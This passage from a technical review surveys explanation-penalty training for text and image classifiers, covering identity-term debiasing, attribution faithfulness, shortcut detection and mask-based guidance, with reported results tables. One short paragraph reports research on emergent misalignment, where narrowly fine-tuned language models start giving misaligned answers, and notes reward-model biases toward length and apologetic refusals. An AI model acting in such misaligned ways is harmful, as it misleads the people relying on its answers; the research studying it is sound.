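where $e_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in the token's embedding and $f$ is the model's output.

A penalty can push this score to zero while the model's output still depends on the word. Suppose the output is $f=3e_1-3e_2$ for a token with the embedding $(e_1,e_2)$. A word with the embedding $(1,1)$ scores zero, but replacing it with a word with the embedding $(1,0)$ would raise the output by 3. The zero means only that the word has the same effect as a blank token whose embedding is all zeros.

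Text annotations also differ from image annotations in that people usually highlight the words that justify a label, as Zaidan and colleagues' annotators did with film reviews. The penalty therefore pulls attributions towards the marked words as well as away from the others. If developers already know which words are misleading, they can use a word list instead of annotating each text. They could also delete those words from every text, so a penalty is only worthwhile if it works better than deletion.

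### Identity terms in toxicity and hate-speech detection

Abusive comments often mention a social group, and a classifier trained on them can learn that the group's name is itself a sign of abuse. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, give the example of a network that rated "I am gay" toxic with probability 0.915 and "I am straight" with probability 0.085. They trained on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, about a tenth of them toxic, and added the term

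$$\lambda\sum_i (a_i-t_i)^2$$

to the usual loss. Here $a_i$ is the token's attribution by integrated gradients. The target $t_i$ is zero for identity terms. For every other token it equals the attribution itself, so those tokens add nothing to the penalty. After training with this term, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

Liu and Avci also tested the network on sentences made from templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful", filled with different identity terms. The last column of the table sums the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags.

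| Training method | F1, Wikipedia comments | AUC, templates | Inequality in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| Identity terms replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on identity terms | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The template test is convincing because it changes only the suspect word and measures the prediction rather than the attribution. Replacing the identity terms also equalised the false positives, but made the classifier much worse on real comments. The penalty's small gain on real comments is harder to interpret because none of the comparisons penalised randomly chosen words. Computing integrated gradients raised the training time from 1 minute to 6 with 10 steps and to 30 with 50 steps. Liu and Avci acknowledge that the penalised classifier neglects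 an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to preserve this use of context. They worked with BERT, a language model pre-trained on general text, and fine-tuned it to detect hate speech. Their attribution measures how much the "hate" score changes when they mask a word, averaged over many versions of the sentence in which a language model has rewritten the neighbouring words:

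$$\phi(w)=\mathbb E_{\text{contexts}}\big[s(x)-s(x\setminus w)\big].$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of the sentence and $s(x\setminus w)$ is its score with the word $w$ masked. The penalty is the sum of $\phi(w)^2$ over 25 group identifiers. Because $\phi$ is an average, a word may still raise the score in some contexts if it lowers the score in others.

The training posts came from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The researchers also tested each classifier on New York Times articles containing the identifiers. They assumed these articles were free of hate speech, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score 100% on them. Accuracy on the articles is therefore meaningful only alongside the F1 score on the posts.

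| Training method | Gab: F1 | Gab: accuracy on articles | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: accuracy on articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.9 | 77.8% | 55.4 | 92.3% |
| Identifiers deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% | 54.6 | 92.5% |
| Penalty, strength 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% | 55.6 | 93.9% |
| Penalty, strength 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% | 55.0 | 95.4% |

On the Gab task, the stronger penalty removed about as many false alarms as deletion, and its F1 was 3 points higher, although F1 varied by about 3 points between runs. Averaging over contexts seems to matter, because a simpler penalty that masked the word only in its original sentence scored 64.1 on Gab and 89.4% on the articles, hardly different from deletion.

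### Evaluation on unfamiliar text

Identity terms are an unusually easy case because a short list covers the suspected shortcut. For most tasks, researchers have only words highlighted as justification for the label, and they hope that a model that follows these will handle new text better. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) checked whether this happens, using three kinds of test. The first uses other datasets for the same task. The second uses contrast sets, in which people edit real examples in ways that may change the right answer, such as changing "big dog" to "small dog". A model gets credit only if it answers the original and all its edited versions correctly. The third uses artificial sentences to check particular abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors.

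The researchers trained BigBird, a language model that accepts long texts, on two tasks. For sentiment analysis, they trained it on short film reviews (the SST dataset) and tested it on Amazon, Yelp and longer film reviews. For natural-language inference, which means classifying whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, they trained it on the e-SNLI dataset and tested it on MNLI. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference, averaged over three runs. The "distance" penalty is the average absolute difference between attributions and human markings. The "ranking" penalty only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones.

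| Penalty | SST (familiar) | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, distance | 93.9 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input times gradient, distance | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input times gradient, ranking | 94.4 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

No penalty significantly improved results on the familiar datasets, but several improved results on other datasets. The best penalty depended on the task. The ranking penalty scored highest on MNLI but did worse than no penalty on the unfamiliar reviews. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it may be too lenient for sentiment, because a marked word only has to score slightly above the others to satisfy it.

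On contrast sets made from film reviews, the share of fully correct groups rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with input times gradient and the distance penalty. On inference, it rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%. On the artificial sentences, penalties on input times gradient lowered the failure rate, penalties on attention lowered it less reliably, and penalties on a separately trained explainer raised it.

General lists of emotional words worked nearly as well as individual highlighting on the other review datasets. With input times gradient and the distance penalty, the lists gave 95.8% on long film reviews, compared with 95.5% for individual highlighting. The lists did worse on the artificial sentences, where only one of the penalties that used them beat ordinary training.

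These gains are encouraging but uncertain. Without a penalty, accuracy on the long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across the three runs, so one bad run could account for much of the difference. Comparing the penalised models with unpenalised ones also cannot show whether the gains came from greater reliance on the highlighted words.

### Guided and non-guided attributions

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether an explanation penalty makes a classifier rely more on the highlighted words. They call attributions from the method used in the penalty *guided* and those from any other method *non-guided*. If the classifier does rely more on the highlighted words, non-guided attributions should also shift towards them. If only the guided attributions change, training has probably lowered the penalty without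 changing what the classifier relies on.

This can happen because BigBird, like BERT, is a transformer, a network whose layers repeatedly exchange information between word positions. *Attention* weights control how much information each position takes from the others. By the top layer, a word's position may hold mostly information about another word.

In a simplified example, a text has two words, each represented by a single number, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and annotators highlighted only the first. A lower layer could store $0.25x_1+0.75x_2$ at the first position. If the top layer then gave that position all its attention, a penalty on top-layer attention would be zero. The output would still be $0.25x_1+0.75x_2$, so the unmarked word would count three times as much as the marked one.

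Top-layer attention is a *local* attribution because it describes a single layer. A *global* attribution, such as attention rollout or input times gradient, covers the whole network. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights through all the layers. In the two-word example it gives 0.25 and 0.75, which reveals the dependence on the unmarked word.

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird on 6,920 sentences from SST with the same distance penalty as Joshi and colleagues, running each method 15 times. They guided top-layer attention, attention rollout or input times gradient. For the non-guided check, they added ALTI and DecompX, more elaborate global methods that trace how each word's contribution passes through the layers. These two did best on the faithfulness tests, which measured how predictions changed when the researchers kept or removed the highest-scoring words.

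They measured plausibility by AUC, the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen highlighted word scores higher than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one. Random scoring would give 50. "Joint" training in the table adds the penalty to the ordinary loss, as earlier studies did. The last three columns give F1, averaged over the positive and negative classes.

| Training | Plausibility: top-layer attention | Plausibility: rollout | Plausibility: DecompX | F1: SST | F1: long film reviews | F1: Yelp |
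|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Joint, attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Joint, rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Constrained, attention guided | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Constrained, rollout guided | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Constrained, input times gradient guided | 63.9 | 42.9 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

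Joint training on attention raised the plausibility of top-layer attention from 36 to 79 but left rollout and DecompX almost unchanged. Attention plausibility rose only from 37 to 45 in the layer below and hardly moved in the lower layers that the researchers show. This suggests that the training had little effect on what the classifier used, although the slight rise in ALTI, from 59.0 to 64.5, means there may have been some.

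When the researchers guided rollout instead, joint training barely changed any attribution, including rollout itself. The explanation loss stayed at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that the network reached when trained on that loss alone. Raising the penalty strength lowered the explanation loss but increased prediction error. The strength that gives the best predictions is therefore too weak to change the explanation much.

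Yet this penalty raised F1 on the long film reviews from 91.0 to 92.7 while barely changing any attribution, so greater reliance on highlighted words cannot easily explain the improvement. The distribution of the runs suggests another explanation. Much of the average gain came from fewer runs doing badly on unfamiliar text, and when attention was guided, the standard deviation on the long film reviews fell from 4.4 to 2.4.

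### Forcing the classifier to use the highlighted words

To see what would happen if the penalty did take full effect, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a constraint:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b .$$

The classifier minimises its prediction error $L_{\text{cls}}$ while keeping the explanation loss $L_{\text{expl}}$ below a bound $b$, which is set near the lowest value reached by training on the explanation loss alone. In the constrained rows of the table, guiding attention still hardly changed the other attributions. Guiding rollout raised DecompX from 57.5 to 81.3 and ALTI from 59.0 to 87.9, which is good evidence that the classifier relied more on the highlighted words.

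But these classifiers predicted worse. Guiding rollout lowered F1 by 3.3 points on SST and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the four unfamiliar datasets. The loss was at least as large on familiar text, so the constraint seems to weaken prediction generally, not just under distribution shift. Guiding input times gradient lowered F1 by 2.8 points on SST but by 15 points on the long film reviews, where the results also varied greatly between runs.

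A likely reason is that the explanation loss is too strict. For rollout, the target divides all the importance equally among the highlighted words and gives none to the rest. Some highlighted words matter more than others, and the unmarked text can hold useful evidence, as Zaidan and colleagues found. The SST highlights are also imperfect, because a program derived them from sentiment ratings of individual phrases. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a network must change its computations in many layers to satisfy a global constraint, which restricts the features it can use.

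The constraint also held less well on new text, where developers most need it, than on familiar text. When rollout was the guided attribution, its plausibility, or agreement with the human markings, rose from 27.9 to 89.1 on held-out SST sentences, but only from 37.1 to 69.4 on 50 annotated Yelp reviews and from 49.6 to 62.8 on the long film reviews.

Neither F1 on SST nor plausibility on any dataset predicted which runs would do well on unfamiliar reviews. The study covers one pre-trained model and one task, and its penalties encourage the model to rely on highlighted words instead of suppressing a known shortcut. The study casts doubt on the usual explanation of the gains that Joshi and colleagues reported, but much less on Liu and Avci's result, which did not depend on any attribution being faithful.

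### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models on six datasets so that the models' attention matched highlighted words. The benefits varied with the model and the task, though BERT improved on arguments about topics absent from its training data. The informativeness of the highlights did not predict which tasks would benefit, although the researchers had expected the most informative highlights to help most. They measured informativeness by how little a model's confidence in the correct answer changed when it received only the highlighted words.

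Overlap with human highlights remains a common measure of success. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the overlap between the classifier's attention and human highlights, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.019 without supervision to 0.572 with the strongest penalty. Ferreira and colleagues' results show that such a rise can mean little, because the penalty trains attention directly. A better sign of success is that removing the words with high attention noticeably reduced performance.

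A planted shortcut allows a clearer test. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, built a text version of Decoy MNIST from film reviews and trained BERT on it. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 0.1%, so the classifier must have relied almost entirely on the decoy. The 2017 gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 64.7%, and a variant that also penalises gradients at nearby inputs raised it to 83.0%. The standard deviations were large, 19.7 and 12.3 points, but the penalty clearly reduced the use of a shortcut the researchers could specify exactly.

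Some researchers have tried to do without human markings. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, penalise the quarter of tokens with the largest attributions in each text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on three kinds of text at a time and tested it on a fourth. Twitter posts were the hardest, and the table shows how far F1 fell from the training domains to the new one.

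| Training method | Fall in F1 on Twitter posts | Fall in F1 on film reviews | Fall in F1 on hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.244 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Full method, random tokens instead | 0.261 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

Choosing tokens by attribution gave a small advantage on Twitter, about the size of the standard deviation between runs, and almost none on reviews. Existing methods that use no attributions did equally well. On Twitter, this method's F1 was 0.706, and three of the others scored between 0.703 and 0.707. The rule also treats a misleading word the same as a word such as "excellent", which should have a large attribution. The researchers computed attributions at the last layer, where each position already contains information from other words, so their penalty may share the weakness of top-layer attention.

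Harkare and colleagues first hoped to predict the fall in F1 from how much a model's attributions changed between domains, but the correlation was 0.21 with one version of the measure and 0.007 with another.

### Finding shortcuts and editing them out

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) provides a check for text that does not use attributions and so would avoid the problem that Ferreira and colleagues found. The procedure automatically finds possible shortcuts, then tests whether a trained classifier depends on them.

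A large language model first reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program runs this code on the training data and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in both halves of the data. It then looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the associated one. A classifier that uses the pattern should wrongly predict the associated label unusually often on these examples.

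For the patterns that remain, one language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the meaning. The measure of reliance is the average change in the probability of the associated label,

$$\Delta p=p(y\mid x_{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x).$$

A clearly negative value means the classifier was using something the edit removed. In a human audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct answer.

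On MNLI, the procedure selected ten patterns, including known shortcuts such as word overlap between the two sentences. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pairing of a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second, although the odds of the associated label were about ten times as high when this pattern was present. A classifier therefore may not use a pattern that is associated with a label in the data, and penalising a pattern it does not use would correct nothing.

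Ravuru and Srivastava tested five patterns on SST and eight on longer film reviews, and found that BERT relied on none of them. This matters for the earlier studies because sentiment analysis was the only task in Ferreira and colleagues' study and one of the two main tasks in Joshi and colleagues'. If the task contains few simple shortcuts, a penalty has little to remove. However, the finding comes from a single run, and the test almost guarantees it. The patterns were mostly sentiment words, and an edit that preserves the sentiment has to express it in some other way, so the prediction should stay the same even if the classifier relies heavily on such words.

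Ravuru and Srivastava's test is well suited to evaluating explanation penalties, although they did not use it for this. A developer could measure $\Delta p$ for an identity term before and after training with a penalty. Because the test changes the text and measures the output, moving computations to a lower layer would not hide the model's dependence on the term. However, the test finds only patterns that someone can write as code, which excludes topic and style, and an edit may change other properties of the text along with the target.

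The repair consisted of retraining only the classifier's last layer on data in which each pattern was equally common with every label. On a dataset of online comments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. This kind of repair is now a competing alternative to explanation penalties, as is deleting words.

### Large language models and reward models

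Kamp and colleagues used models with between 110 and 160 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They mention a 2024 project that trained the attention of Llama-2-7b, which has 7 billion parameters, but that project aimed to produce better explanations. Researchers working on larger models have mostly used attributions to choose or weight training tokens, rather than as a penalty.

*TAME* (2026) applies this idea to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, masking the 40% of training tokens with the highest attributions reduced misaligned answers 23-fold and 36-fold respectively, whereas masking the same number of random tokens did not reduce them. In Llama, medical words were underrepresented among the tokens with the highest attributions, and words expressing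 unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "safe" and "just", ranked highest. Because of the random control, this is stronger evidence for the attributions than most of the penalty studies offer. It shows that the attributions identified harmful training signals, but does not show that penalising them would work.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) proposes a similar use for future work on training from human preferences, giving more weight to the tokens that account for the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer. Its experiments show only that masking an average of about two input tokens was enough to change a wrong prediction.

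Shortcuts also matter in reward models, which score a language model's answers during such training. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery half of their procedure on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, and found associations with length, formatting and apologetic refusals. They had no reward model to test, so they showed these patterns only in the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that its trained reward model was much less sensitive to length than those trained with two methods designed to reduce that sensitivity. Its training method separates factors in the model's internal representation, and does not need an attribution penalty or a person to name length as the shortcut.

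## Comparisons between methods and the cost of annotation, 2022 to 2026

Researchers usually tested a new explanation penalty with their own choice of datasets, network and settings, so the published scores are hard to compare. Friedrich and colleagues ran six methods under the same conditions: the gradient penalty, its Grad-CAM version, the influence penalty, CDEP, HINT and CAIPI's counterexamples. They used Decoy MNIST, Decoy Fashion-MNIST and skin-lesion photographs from the 2019 ISIC collection, some of which contain the coloured patches. In the main experiment, every method had a correct mask for every training image.

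### Six methods on the same data

The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Gradient penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
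| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary training on data without decoys | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

The oldest and simplest penalty did as well as any of its successors, and on both decoy datasets it restored accuracy to the level of a network trained without decoys. HINT had no effect on Decoy Fashion-MNIST. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding a network for using the right region is not enough to stop it from using a shortcut. Their version of HINT penalises the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and a mask of the object, whereas the original constrains only the ranking of regions.

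No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions. The researchers had removed all the photographs with patches from the test set, so a network that takes a patch as a sign of a benign lesion could not make that mistake. Accuracy on this test set is therefore weak evidence of whether a correction worked.

The researchers also measured how strongly the explanations highlighted the shortcut. To compute their *wrong reason* score, they kept only the positive attributions, rescaled them to between 0 and 1, and counted a pixel as active if it exceeded a threshold. The score is the percentage of the masked area that is active. They computed it with three explanation methods, regardless of which one the penalty had used in training.

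| Training method | Decoy MNIST: input gradient | Decoy MNIST: Grad-CAM | Decoy MNIST: LIME | Skin: input gradient | Skin: Grad-CAM | Skin: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23 | 39 | 60 | 33 | 35 | 64 |
| Gradient penalty | 0 | 13 | 32 | 17 | 27 | 59 |
| Gradient penalty on Grad-CAM | 12 | 2 | 33 | 12 | 1 | 35 |
| Influence penalty | 2 | 15 | 38 | 17 | 29 | 58 |
| CDEP | 15 | 28 | 38 | 26 | 5 | 67 |
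| HINT | 12 | 47 | 54 | 31 | 22 | 61 |
| Counterexamples | 7 | 15 | 37 | 33 | 37 | 62 |

As with Ferreira and colleagues' text classifiers, a penalty scores best when it is evaluated with the explanation method used in training. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty scores 0 by input gradients and 13 by Grad-CAM (lower is better), while the Grad-CAM penalty scores 12 by input gradients and 2 by Grad-CAM. Most scores also fell under methods that the penalty had not used, so its effect extends beyond the explanation it was trained on.

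The score and the accuracy can also give conflicting results. HINT raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST by almost 18 points, yet Grad-CAM highlighted the squares more in its networks than in ordinary ones. The gradient penalty restored accuracy completely, but LIME still marked about a third of the square as important. LIME is probably wrong here, because the test squares have random shades and a network that relied on them heavily could not have matched the baseline.

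The skin lesion data have no such accuracy test. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores there as evidence that the methods work even when accuracy does not improve. Most of the scores fell, but not all. With CDEP, the patch score dropped from 35 to 5 when measured with Grad-CAM but rose from 64 to 67 with LIME. Counterexamples hardly changed the scores.

### Arbitrary masks and small sets of annotations

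As a control, Friedrich and colleagues repeated the decoy experiments with an arbitrary mask, a small rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, which covered neither the object nor the grey square. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST: arbitrary | Decoy MNIST: correct | Decoy Fashion-MNIST: arbitrary | Decoy Fashion-MNIST: correct |
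|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +31.1 |
| Gradient penalty on Grad-CAM | −4.2 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +20.3 |
| Influence penalty | −22.1 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +18.4 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +29.4 |

CDEP gained almost as much from a useless mask as from a correct one on Decoy MNIST, and two thirds as much on Decoy Fashion-MNIST. Most of its improvement on these datasets therefore does not depend on what the annotator marked. Shrestha and colleagues found the same problem in visual question answering. The influence penalty, by contrast, performed far worse with a wrong mask than with no correction.

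The gradient penalty passes this control, since it lost between 83% and 95% of its gain when the mask was arbitrary. The negative results from question answering therefore do not apply to a mask placed directly on a shortcut, at least when the shortcut is a small square with its own pixels.

Annotating all 60,000 training images would be impractical outside an experiment, so the researchers also tried random subsets of the masks. The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the decoy. Counterexamples needed many more, since each one corrects a single image while all the confounded originals stay in the training data. When the masks covered only half of the square, counterexamples gained 6.7 points on Decoy MNIST instead of 20.0, because the altered copies still contained the other half. The gradient penalty worked almost as well with these half masks as with complete ones.

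Developers often discover a shortcut only after training a model, so Friedrich and colleagues trained networks normally for 50 passes through the data before switching on each correction. Four of the six methods recovered the lost accuracy, although accuracy first dropped sharply with the gradient penalty. CDEP and the influence penalty did not.

### Bounding boxes on larger datasets

Grey squares are easy to mark, but tracing the outline of every object in an ordinary photograph is slow. Drawing a rectangle around each object is much faster, but the rectangle also includes some background. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) examined whether such boxes are good enough. They took networks that others had pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two standard collections of photographs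 that often show several kinds of object at once.

They compared four losses that penalise attributions for disagreeing with a box. The table uses an image of four pixels with a box around the first two, where only the first pixel shows the object. It gives each loss for three possible attribution maps, rescaled so that the largest value is 1. A lower loss is better.

| Loss | What it measures | Object only (1, 0, 0, 0) | Whole box (1, 1, 0, 0) | Whole image (1, 1, 1, 1) |
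|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Average distance between map and box | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Average of −log(attribution) inside the box | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty, for any attribution | Sum of squared attributions outside the box | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Energy | Minus the share of positive attribution inside the box | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The first two losses push the network to use the whole box, including the background in its corners, and the cross-entropy does not discourage it from using the rest of the image. The gradient penalty and the energy loss do not constrain which parts of the box the network uses. The energy loss, which Rao and colleagues introduced as a training objective, also rewards attribution inside the box. Because it is a ratio, shrinking all attributions equally does not lower it.

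The energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification performance and the share of attribution inside the boxes. It was also least affected by careless annotation. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% barely changed its results but made those of the L1 loss markedly worse. The L1 loss was better only at making the highlighted area match the box, which is what it optimises.

Few images needed bounding boxes. With 25 annotated images, 1% of the VOC training set, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, and F1 fell by only 0.3 points. Annotating 10% of the images worked about as well as annotating all of them. Annotating 25 images can therefore change a network's explanations, but the energy loss directly maximises the share of attribution inside the boxes, so a rise in that share does not measure how much the network's use of the background changed.

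Most of these networks classified slightly worse as their explanations improved. The test photographs came from the same source as the training ones, so the background was still a useful clue, but the guided networks relied on it less. Exceptions included one type of network that gained 7.2 points in attribution share and 1.4 in F1.

Penalising explanations also adds computation to training. Rao and colleagues found that penalising attributions at an intermediate layer instead of at the pixels made training 1.7 times as fast and improved the pixel-level maps almost as much.

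Their test under distribution shift used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. In training, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, while in the test set each kind is equally likely to appear on either. The researchers used boxes around the bird for 1% of the training images. They also reversed the task, so that the network had to recognise the background and the region outside the box counted as relevant. The table gives accuracy on waterbirds shown on land, the group on which ordinary networks were least accurate.

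| Training method | Task: recognise the bird | Task: recognise the background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 58.8% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 62.8% |

The reversed version works as a control, although Rao and colleagues do not present it as one. Bird and background always match in training, so the labels are the same for both tasks, and only the boxes indicate which one to learn. For a waterbird on land, any answer is right for one task and wrong for the other, so the two figures for ordinary training add up to 100%. A penalty that worked only by regularising the network, whatever the boxes contained, would have left the sum at 100%. With the energy loss it is 118.9%, so the content of the boxes mattered. But the correction is far from complete, since the guided networks still misclassified 44% of these birds.

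### Changing the images instead of the explanations

A mask can also be used to edit the training images. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared the two uses. They pasted Fashion-MNIST clothing onto small colour photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a background whose subject matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in the test set.

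They tested the four VisFIS objectives of Ying and colleagues separately. The most effective was sufficiency, which trains the network on copies of the images that show only the object. It raised test accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for alignment and invariance, the two objectives that constrain the explanation. These two had their largest effect on the explanations, increasing the attribution that fell on the object by up to 14 points.

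The object-only copies helped most with the square and with strongly correlated backgrounds, because they contain neither. They helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the object. The explanation constraints were more competitive on the colour cast, though their gains were still small and inconsistent. Ying and colleagues had obtained their best results by combining all four objectives, but here the combination often did worse than the best single objective.

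The test conditions favoured every method. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its accuracy on test images with random shortcuts, which a developer with only confounded data would not have. They also assembled the images themselves, so the masks were exact. Under these conditions, someone who had already paid for object masks would usually gain more by training on the masked images than by penalising gradients. The experiment did not cover cases where only a few dozen masks exist, so this advice does not extend to them.

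### Masks from a program

Generating masks automatically saves people the work of drawing them. General segmentation models such as Segment Anything (SAM) can outline the objects in a photograph, but they do not identify which object matters for the task. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with ALIGN, which trains a small mask-making network alongside the classifier.

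The mask-maker produces a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. With $f_y$ for the classifier's probability of the correct class and $M$ for the mask, it minimises

$$\big[f_y(x\odot M)-f_y(x\odot(1-M))-1\big]^2$$

plus penalties on large and ragged masks. The bracket is zero if the classifier is certain of the right answer from the masked-in part of the image and gives it no probability from the rest. The classifier then trains to predict the label and to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask, and the two networks take turns.

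Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, and on Terra Incognita, which has wildlife pictures from four locations. The table gives accuracy when the training and test images came from the same collection or location. It omits the VLCS collection Caltech101, where every version scored at least 99.7%.

| Source of masks | VOC2007 | LabelMe | SUN09 | Location 38 | Location 43 | Location 46 | Location 100 |
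|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.4% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 77.9% | 76.4% | 72.7% | 88.5% |
| ALIGN without masks | 85.6% | 80.3% | 81.8% | 77.4% | 74.9% | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| SAM | 85.5% | 77.7% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 73.1% | 89.1% |
| Pixel brightness | 86.9% | 78.8% | 80.1% | 78.0% | 70.1% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Learned masks (full ALIGN) | 86.9% | 80.2% | 82.5% | 83.6% | 72.5% | 77.3% | 90.5% |

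The learned masks did best on five of these seven datasets, but did worse than ordinary training on LabelMe and Location 43. Using a poor mask can lower accuracy compared with using none, as SAM's masks did on all four VLCS collections.

The brightness row is an unintended control. There is no good reason to train a network to attend to bright pixels, yet doing so matched the learned masks on VOC2007 and beat SAM on most of the sets. Part of ALIGN's improvement may therefore come from constraining the Grad-CAM map at all, whichever mask is used. The much larger gain at Location 38, where brightness hardly helped, is better evidence for the learned masks.

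To test performance under distribution shift, the researchers trained on one VLCS collection at a time and tested on each of the other three. Of the five methods they compared, ALIGN had the highest accuracy on 8 of the 12 pairs. Its average accuracy over all 12 was 65.9%, against 64.6% for ordinary training. It did worse than ordinary training on four pairs, including 7.6 points worse when trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101.

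ALIGN's masks also cannot distinguish a core feature from a spurious one that predicts the label equally well. The mask-maker selects whatever allows the classifier to predict the label, so it can remove clutter that does not help prediction. But if every wolf in the training set stands in snow and the classifier relies on the snow, a mask that selects the snow satisfies the formula.

Other substitutes for human masks have the same problem. In *Batch-CAM*, Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli (2025) trained Grad-CAM maps to resemble the average image of each class, which changed accuracy on plain MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by a few tenths of a point at most. If a class has a shortcut in a fixed place, its average image contains the shortcut. Training still requires knowledge of the task, but people don't have to supply it by drawing masks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026)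 reports that guidance from language made networks less dependent on backgrounds in Waterbirds, and on hair colour in a set of portraits where hair colour was correlated with gender.

### Shortcuts that nobody has noticed

A person can only mask a shortcut they know about. Explanations are supposed to reveal shortcuts, as LIME did with the newsgroup headers. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how well they do this when the user does not already suspect one.

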